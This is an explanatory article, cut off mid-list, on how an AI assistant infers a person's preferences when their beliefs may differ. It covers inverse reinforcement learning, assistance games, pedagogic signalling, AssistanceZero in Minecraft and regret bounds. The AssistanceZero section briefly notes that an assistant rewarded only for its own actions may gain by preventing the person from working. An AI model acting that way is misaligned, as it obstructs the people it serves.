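# How an AI assistant works with a person whose preferences are unknown or whose beliefs differ from its own

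## Two things an assistant may not know: what a person wants and what a person believes

An AI assistant works with a person on a task and tries to achieve what that person wants. It may be a program that books tables, a robot that fetches things in a kitchen, or a language model that writes code. People seldom state everything they want, so the assistant has to infer much of it from what they do and say. Economists and computer scientists have studied that inference for decades, usually assuming that the person has correct beliefs and acts sensibly on them. But people misremember opening hours and misjudge how a machine will respond to its controls. An assistant may therefore not know what a person wants, and it may also disagree with them about the facts. Such a disagreement, or *belief divergence*, makes preferences harder to infer, because the same action can come from an unusual taste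 or an ordinary mistake. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) treats both goals and beliefs as parts of a collaborator's hidden state, which the other party may be unable to observe directly.

### A person walks past a café

A person walks past a café and eats at a restaurant farther on. Suppose that half of all people prefer the café and that one person in five, whatever their taste, wrongly believes it is closed. Everyone goes to their favorite of the places they think are open.

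| Prefers | Believes the café is | Share of people | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | open | 0.4 | café |
| Café | closed | 0.1 | restaurant |
| Restaurant | open | 0.4 | restaurant |
| Restaurant | closed | 0.1 | restaurant |

The 0.6 of people who walk past consist of 0.1 who prefer the café and 0.5 who don't. The chance that this person prefers it is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1/6. An assistant that ignores false beliefs leaves the second row out of its table and concludes that the chance is zero.

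The difference between 1/6 and zero matters when the assistant has to act. Suppose it must book a table for next time, and call the difference in value between a right and a wrong booking the stake. Booking the restaurant without asking is right 5 times in 6. If the assistant asks first and gets a true answer, the booking is right every time, so asking is worthwhile when the inconvenience is less than 1/6 of the stake. This 1/6 of the stake is the *value of information*, which is the expected value of deciding after the answer minus the expected value of the best decision without it. The assistant that concluded zero sees no value in the question, so it will not ask if asking causes any inconvenience.

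Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result in a more general setting. Their assistant can carry out a proposal, drop it, or hand the decision to the person. If sending messages doesn't lower the payoff and the person never makes mistakes, handing over the decision is always at least as good as the alternatives, because the average of the larger of two payoffs is never less than the larger of their averages. If sending messages does lower the payoff, an assistant that is certain of the person's utility never hands over the decision, even to a person with perfect judgement.

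Unreliable answers lower the value of asking. If the person misstates their preference one time in ten, the question in the café example is worth 1/6 − 1/10, or 1/15 of the stake. If they misstate it at least one time in six, the question is worth nothing, because the restaurant would be at least as good a bet even if they answered "the café". This example covers only a single booking, though, and Chen and colleagues point out that a request for clarification may improve the work over a longer run even when the user would rather not have it at that moment.

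Asking "which do you like?" reveals a preference. In this example, the answer "the café" also reveals a false belief, because the only people who like the café but walk past it are those who think it is closed. Asking doesn't correct that belief, so the person will walk past again tomorrow if left to choose alone. Telling the person "the café is open" corrects the belief, and what the person does next reveals the preference. The one walker in six who turns round prefers the café, and those who carry on prefer the restaurant, provided they believed what they heard. Telling therefore helps most when the person will make the next choice, and asking helps most when the assistant will.

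### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually write such problems as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the economists' and the computer scientists' versions, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a *reward function* r(s, a) that scores each action in each state, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the state that follows, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies Bellman's equation:

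V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The symbol r represents what the person wants, and p represents what they believe about the effects of actions. Their *world model* includes p and their beliefs about the present state. The person's choice depends on the whole expression in the brackets, so someone observing the choice can't see r and p separately.

In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the decision maker does not see the full state and acts on a probability distribution over it. Bayes' rule updates that distribution by making the new probability of each state proportional to its old probability times the probability of the latest observation in that state. Someone who half remembers that the café has shut, and then sees a light in the window, has this kind of uncertainty about whether it is open.

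*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of uses data from 110 million Google Maps trips and a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The café problem can arise there too, because a driver who avoids a road may dislike it or may wrongly expect a traffic jam.

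When two agents make decisions, each one's *best response* is the policy that maximises its expected reward given the other's policy and its own world model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and an assistant share one payoff but see different facts. The person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 3 if legacy code runs on 1.0, 5 if modern code runs on 2.0, −5 if modern code runs on 1.0 and crashes the machine, −1 if legacy code runs on 2.0 and fails harmlessly, and 0 if no code runs.

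If the assistant always asks before running any code, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code would lose 1 on average, and to agree on 2.0, where it would gain 2. The pair then earns 1 on average. *Commitment* means that one side fixes and reveals its policy before the other responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. If the assistant commits to running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, the person's best response stays the same and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

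### Noise and error

People do not always pick the option they value most. The usual allowance for this is the *Boltzmann* rule, under which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β · value of a) / Σ exp(β · value of b), with the sum over all available actions b

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. If the café is worth 2 and the restaurant 1, a person with β = 1 chooses the café with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73. The probability rises to 0.95 at β = 3 and falls to 0.5 at β = 0. Under this rule, people make larger mistakes less often.

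Noise of this kind can substitute for a false belief in the assistant's model, but only for a while. Suppose each person values their favourite place 1 point above the other and β is 1.61, so that people go to their favourite 5 times in 6. After one walk past the café, an assistant that allows for noise but not false beliefs puts the chance that the person prefers the café at 1/6, the same as the earlier figure. After ten walks past, it puts the chance at about one in ten million. An assistant that allows for a lasting false belief but not noise stays at 1/6, because a café-lover who thinks the café is closed walks past every time. If the person does think it is closed, they would walk past whatever their taste, so the first assistant has become confident on evidence that isn't informative about taste.

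Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn of this risk in general terms in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a choice plus random error may predict the next cigarette well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

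The ambiguity extends beyond the café example. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and short-sightedness. They then assume an observer who knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so further observation could not help.

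Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The walk past the café fits a sensible person who likes the restaurant, but it fits equally well a person who likes the café and always picks the worst option, or someone with no preferences who just walks that way.

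Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues gives a bound on how well an assistant can be guaranteed to do in this state of ignorance. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best available policy. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, under some reward function its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. The absurd explanations are close to the shortest available, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function, so that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and acts against those wants, adds almost nothing to the length. These results hold for any programming language that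 can express such operations briefly. They conjecture that the explanation a reasonable observer would accept is markedly longer, and offer qualitative support for this remaining step.

Much of the theorem's force comes from allowing planners unlike any real person. If the observer may assume that the person plans well and can only be misinformed, most of the absurd explanations are ruled out. The café example still holds, however, because both kinds of walker in it are perfectly rational. An assistant whose model can't represent the belief that the café is closed will record a dislike of the café instead, and there may be no sign of the error. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel choices, warns that when a model leaves out relevant states, the reward it learns may include beliefs and constraints.

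An older ambiguity in IRL is milder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when a person is noisily rational and the observer knows their world model, their behaviour determines the reward only up to *shaping*. Adding any function Φ(s) of the current state to the reward and subtracting γ times the function's expected value in the next state leaves every choice the same. Observing an optimal agent under enough different transition probabilities can reduce this ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that observing an agent of unknown rationality in more environments need not help.

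### Evidence that breaks the tie

Observed behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from what they believe, so outside information has to fix one of the two. An experimenter can fix the reward. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a study of how people and ChatGPT judge probabilities, assumes a known reward for a correct decision and infers subjects' beliefs from their choices. The assumption is necessary because reward and noise enter the choice formula only as a ratio. The Boltzmann rule has the same property, since doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In other experiments in the study, subjects reported their probabilities directly. In the café example, an observer could similarly ask "do you think it's open?", or put up a large sign and see who still walks by.

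Without such evidence, the observer needs assumptions about how people tend to err, like the one-in-five figure above. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

Evans and colleagues built such assumptions into a model and compared its inferences with human ones. Their simulated agent walks across a grid of streets with donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The model includes many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, noise level and degree of impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the observed path. When the noodle shop is closed and the agent takes a long route past it to the vegetarian café, what can be inferred about its preferences depends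 on its beliefs. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the agent firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it gives no information about whether the agent likes noodles.

In one experiment, 31 people saw one path and 40 saw another, and they wrote their own explanations without knowing whether the agent had its facts right. For both paths, the people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above impatience or efforts to resist temptation. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary human guesses, but it can't show that the guesses are correct, because the walker was a figure on a map with no lunch preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for later work.

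### Same tastes, different decisions

An assistant that has correctly learned a person's tastes may still decide differently on the person's behalf than the person would. Benavoli and colleagues start from the statistician Leonard Savage's classical formula, which values an act by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the person's taste for the outcome in that state, then adding the results. Suppose the person and the assistant agree that a café meal is worth 10, a restaurant meal 6 and a locked door 0. If the person thinks the café has a 50% chance of being open, they value the trip there at 5 and choose the restaurant, but an assistant that puts the chance at 90% values the trip at 9 and books the café.

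They argue that the problem arises when the assistant forms its beliefs about the world independently of the person's and then infers only tastes from the person's choices. That inference can also be wrong. An assistant that interprets the person's choice of restaurant using its own 90% estimate will conclude that a café meal is worth at most 6.7 to this person, when it is worth 10.

Benavoli and colleagues prefer to learn the value of each act without separating the person's beliefs from their tastes. That avoids crediting the person with the assistant's beliefs, but in a case like this one the learned value includes the person's mistake, so the assistant will keep booking the restaurant for someone who would be happier at the café. They make this argument in a short reply to an objection they credit to Garber and colleagues, with no theorem or experiment to support it. They accept that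 differing beliefs undermine the guarantees in their own paper. They propose treating the person and the assistant as separate agents with different utilities, using solution concepts for coalitions, but leave that work for the future.

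## Assistance games: learning a person's goal while helping

Much of the research on assistants sets aside disagreements about the facts and assumes that the assistant is missing only knowledge of the person's goal. The standard model is the *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues designed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to fix two weaknesses of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, a robot that watches someone go for coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently shows a robot very little about making coffee. If they wanted the robot to learn, they would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

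In the *hidden-goal MDP*, an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the assistant also doesn't know the person's goal, but the person is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a second player, who can choose to teach the assistant the goal.

### The parts of the game

The game extends the MDP to two players. It consists of:

- a set of world states s, which both players see
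- a set of actions for each player, with h for the person's action and a for the assistant's
- probabilities p(s′ | s, h, a) for the next state
- a reward parameter θ, which only the person sees and which stays the same throughout
- a reward function r(s, h, a; θ), whose value both players receive
- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

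At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, so both gain when the assistant learns θ, and the game needs no separate reward for teaching or learning.

Both players know the prior, and each knows that the other knows it. The person can therefore predict what the assistant will conclude from each action and choose partly on that basis.

The game also has only one set of probabilities p, so both players agree on how the world works. Both also see the current state, although later versions hide parts of it. The model therefore cannot represent a person who walks past an open café because they think it is closed.

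### What it costs to solve

Finding the best pair of policies looks extremely hard at first, because in a general cooperative game with private observations, each player must allow for everything the other may have seen. Such problems are complete for the complexity class NEXP, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

An assistance game is easier to solve because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. As a result, some optimal pair of policies depends only on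 the current state and the assistant's probabilities for θ.

However, the coordinator has a much larger set of choices at each step. If the person has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰ rules for the person, or nearly 10 million, and combine each with every action of the assistant. POMDPs are hard to solve even without this many choices. The coordinator also has to program both players, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a real person. A more modest aim is to take the person's policy as given and look for the assistant's best response. This is still a POMDP, but it only involves choosing the assistant's actions.

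### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show why a person should sometimes teach the assistant. A paperclip is worth t to the person and a staple is worth 1 − t. The person knows t, but the assistant knows only that t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The person first makes 2 paperclips, 2 staples or 1 of each. The assistant sees this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

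A short-sighted person makes whatever is worth most on their own turn, which is 2 staples if t is below 0.5 and 2 paperclips if it is above. An assistant that sees 2 staples concludes that t lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Since it will learn nothing more, it does best by acting as if t equalled that mean. At t = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

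Suppose a person has t = 0.49. If they make 2 staples, the assistant makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 0.51 each, or 46.92 in total. If they make 1 paperclip and 1 staple, the assistant concludes that t is close to 0.5 and makes 50 more of each. A paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1, so the total is 51. Compared with making 2 staples, making one of each loses the person 0.02 on their own turn and gains them 4.1 on the assistant's.

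The person should make 1 of each whenever 51 is more than they would get from 92 of their preferred item. The limits are where the two are equal:

92(1 − t) = 51, so t = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

92t = 51, so t = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

The assistant has no reason to change its replies when the person adopts this policy. Seeing 2 staples now means that t is below 0.446, which makes 90 staples an even better choice, and seeing 1 of each means that t averages 0.5, where 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind only 45. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. The advantage over the short-sighted policy is largest as t approaches 0.5, where the totals are 51 and 46. (At exactly 0.5 the short-sighted person is indifferent and, in the original example, makes 1 of each too.)

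Teaching helps only the 11% of people whose preferences are almost balanced, and the average gain from it is small. An assistant that ignored the person's move would make 50 of each, and the pair would earn 51.5 on average over all values of t. Learning from a short-sighted person raises the average to 69, and learning from a person who teaches raises it to 69.27. If the assistant knew t from the start, the average would be 69.28.

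### Demonstrations that teach

Teaching made a clearer difference in a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward on each square depends on how close the square is to certain points, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1. The robot infers the weights with a standard form of IRL that assumes the person is noisily rational.

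A short-sighted demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. The teaching demonstrator instead picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, φ_θ is the average φ the robot would expect from a person with weights θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, this path visits both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the rewards is much closer to the truth.

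The experiment compared the two demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 points on the grid. The robot had less regret after the teaching demonstrations, and its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001 on every measure). Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise, because a robot that expects random movement learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfect movement can't distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best path. No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret its movements, whereas a real teacher would have to guess.

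### Reading an action as a message

The robot in that simulation did not know that the demonstrator was teaching. An assistant could instead interpret a person's actions as deliberate hints. Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly for what the actions convey, and an assistant *pragmatic* if it assumes this when interpreting those actions. Fisac and colleagues developed the combination in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2020). According to Li, Shi and colleagues in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Fisac and colleagues argued that people tend to choose actions that provide information about their preferences.

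*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which this changes the outcome. Two blocks are stacked. The person adds a block, then the assistant adds one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wide shape.

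An assistant that uses ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape will put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape might place either block first, so they start at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the assistant's probability for the wide shape is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the assistant adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the starting probability of the wide shape is below 1/3, a person who wants it cannot get it, however rational the assistant assumes them to be.

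A pragmatic assistant takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape had reason to put the block on top, where it would have left no doubt. Even with an ordinary IRL assistant, that person does slightly better by putting the block on top if the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, because it makes fewer when it is surer of the goal. With the pragmatic assistant, the person can now get either shape.

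Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole remaining game under three conditions. Every goal must have at least one action that signals it, and no such action may be a best choice under any other goal. The pair must still be able to get as much reward while signalling as they could if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Both players must also be perfectly rational, or arbitrarily close to it. When these conditions hold, the time needed to find the policies grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player.

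These conditions are hard to meet. Since no action can signal two goals, the person needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip game has only three actions for infinitely many values of t, and teaching in it also means giving up some immediate reward. Perfect rationality matters too. If the person in the block example follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the imagined IRL assistant is equally noisy, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.31, and the pragmatic assistant still builds the tall one. At β = 3 the probability reaches 0.53, just enough for the assistant to build the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation on this example, without testing real people.

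### What if people don't teach?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge an objection from earlier work, that a pragmatic assistant may do worse than an ordinary one if the person isn't trying to teach. Their own example shows how much worse. Suppose that one person in five really does want the wide shape and that nobody makes random errors. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
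|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 100% | 60% |
| Ordinary IRL assistant | 80% | 80% |

The 60% arises because half of the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side without meaning anything by it. The pragmatic assistant is the better choice here only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, and so gives them more control, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. That is true for a person who finds out what the signals mean, but it doesn't help someone who is building for the first time and has never thought of a block as a signal.

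Another difficulty is that the person, as teacher, needs to know what the assistant already believes. Earlier pedagogic models let the person see the assistant's probabilities directly. In a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Li and colleagues call this unrealistic and have the person estimate those probabilities from the assistant's behaviour.

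The person estimates the assistant's beliefs with a *particle filter*, a set of 100 guesses, or particles. After each step, the person updates every guess as the assistant would update its own beliefs. They then give more weight to guesses that make the assistant's latest action likely, and draw 100 new guesses in proportion to the weights. The person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using values that take this estimate into account.

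Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, in which the pair either picks ingredients for a dish that only the person knows or collects rewards on a grid, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The assistant became more confident of the person's true preferences than it did under three other algorithms, including one that allowed for human error but not for the person's estimate of the assistant's beliefs. When the person's rationality, β, was 0.5, the person acted too randomly for the assistant to learn. Unexpectedly, the assistant ended up less sure of the true preference with β = 10 than with β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at teaching through their actions.

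This answers the objection only in part. The simulated person knows the assistant's update rule and tracks 100 hypotheses about its beliefs, and experiments with people are needed to show whether real people do anything similar. The assistant also still calculates as if the person knew its beliefs exactly, on the grounds that the person's estimate should eventually match them. The simulated person's values depend on which algorithm is running, so some of the improvement may come from a better teacher rather than a better assistant.

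### AssistanceZero: building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house. Both can move, place blocks and break them, which gives each over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

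People built the houses freely in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training to use in tests. Real houses have a structure that an assistant can learn. An assistant can dig out a foundation knowing little about the particular house, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. It failed almost completely. The reward signal was very noisy, because the shared reward also depends on what the person does and a sensible guess about an unknown house often turns out wrong. Early in training, PPO learned that building usually loses points, and its assistant ended up building little or nothing. The assistant did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own actions and added an incentive to place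 the right blocks. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from working.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. In chess the program knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. From the history of the game, the network produces four outputs:

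- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- for every position on the grid, a probability for each kind of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

From the current situation, the search tries an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far or that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. It samples the person's response from the predicted actions, works out the resulting state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. When it reaches a new situation, it uses the network's estimate of future reward to update the estimates for the actions that led there. After many such simulations, the assistant prefers the action that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards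 that followed, the true house and the person's actual actions. An extra training term keeps the house predictions from shifting too far towards recent examples. Without it, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%.

### Finding a model of the builder

The search works well only if it predicts the person accurately, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. Models that maximise reward fitted these people badly. One that approximates the Boltzmann rule finished 99% of a house in 10 minutes, while real people finished 80%. It also gave very low probabilities to the actions that people took. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when paired with other models of people.

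Models that imitate the recordings predicted single actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, piKL, uses the imitation model as the starting point for a search that also optimizes for reward. It finished 75% in 10 minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation. Boltzmann noise is still convenient in small examples, but it described people's behavior poorly here.

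Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants that resemble today's products. One works like a code-completion tool and builds when it is confident of what the person would do next. They made another by training that assistant further to imitate the human helper, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The results with simulated builders, on houses that were not in the training set, were:

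| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Assistant's share of house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Completion tool | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
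| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well using its network alone, without search. Its advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation while it is helping.

### The study with real people

In the main test, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first as practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they were working with. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

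AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, it had built the walls too high. When the person removed one block from the top, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. It could do this without a programmed rule because it predicts the whole house, so one broken block changes the probabilities for the others.

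The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper for real people on a large problem, but weaker evidence that this approach beats the usual ways of training assistants. The fine-tuned assistant used for comparison learned from only nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. But they did not build a full RLHF assistant for comparison, partly because it is hard to rate a single step such as a move to the left.

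### How much is it worth to know what someone will do next?

The Minecraft assistant needs a lot of information about the house to be useful, but in other tasks the person's intentions matter much less. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an assistant who share nine known subtasks on a grid of 64 squares. The assistant isn't told which subtask the person is heading for. Completing a subtask earns 100 points, and each step loses 2.

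They model the person's intentions at two levels, single moves and subtasks. On each move, the person takes the best step with probability q + (1 − q)/4 and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random. They set q = 0.9, so the best step has a probability of 0.925. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, this makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. A number α sets how sensibly the person chooses the next subtask. When the person finishes a subtask, the assistant predicts the next one by giving weight α to a sensible person's choice and weight 1 − α to a random choice among those that remain. Between completions, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person move.

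The assistant's policy is a neural network that takes as input both positions, a record of which subtasks are complete, and the probability that each subtask is the person's current target. Across 200 simulated trials, it scored higher than each of three simpler policies that used the same probabilities in cruder ways. With the most reliable movement, it scored 775.2 against 768.5 for the next best policy, and when movement was less reliable it led by about 1 to 2%.

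Lin and colleagues also varied what the assistant knew. It scored 776.1 when it knew the person's true target, 775.2 when it had to infer the target, and 773.4 when it treated every subtask as equally likely. Inferring the target therefore added 1.8 points, less than the penalty for one step. They take the small gap between the first two scores as a sign that inference can replace explicit feedback. But the third score is almost as high, which suggests that the gap is small because knowing the target hardly helped. All nine subtasks have to be done by someone, so the assistant can just do those nearby.

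### Learning both policies from scratch

AssistanceZero needs a model of the person before training can begin. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a person and an assistant can achieve if they start without a common language and learn by playing repeatedly. In each of T rounds, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference may change from round to round.

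A policy for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each of the person's actions. With 10 preferences and 5 actions on each side, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Once the assistant's responses are fixed, the person can choose the action that leads to the best result, so adding another useful response helps less when the person already has more good options. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and efficient algorithms can come within a known factor of their maximum without checking every pair of policies.

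That factor is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret as 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players earned. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players' average is guaranteed to eventually come close to 0.57 or exceed it. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

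Total regret over T rounds in the general method grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows only like T^(1/2), and the same improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the T^(1/2) rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

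The method requires the person to work out a good pair of policies, play their own half and seldom change it, while the assistant keeps adapting to whatever the person is doing. The assistant can use any learning algorithm that follows a changing target well enough, but the person has to follow a particular algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who act in their own way. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which a helper in someone's house or on their computer often can't.

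The proofs also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits to what a pair can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. This would happen, for example, if a person came to like what the assistant kept giving them. The available actions are also fixed, so the assistant can't learn about the person by changing their options.

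## The Maze-Maker experiment: learning preferences by changing a person's options

A hallway has doors to three rooms, A, B and C. When every door is open, a person goes to room A every day. An assistant watching this learns that A is the person's favourite, but it can't learn how B compares with C, however many days it watches. If the assistant shuts the door to A for a day and the person goes to B, it learns that the person prefers B to C.

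These two responses show the order in which the person ranks the rooms, but not how much more they value one than another. Suppose rooms A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the person. To find B's value relative to the other two, the assistant could offer a choice between B and a passage that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. The person takes the passage only when p is above 1/2, so B's value must be halfway between those of A and C.

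Distance can serve the same purpose. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent on a grid that heads for square x from wherever it starts. After the experimenter adds walls, the agent goes to square y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay, choosing y when x is seven steps farther away means that y is worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, as much as x to the agent.

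### Choosing a policy means choosing an environment

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied an assistant that changes a person's options through its own behaviour. As in the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the two share a reward function that only the person knows. They play a series of episodes, each with three steps:

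1. The assistant commits to a policy π₁ and reveals it.
2. The person responds with a policy π₂.
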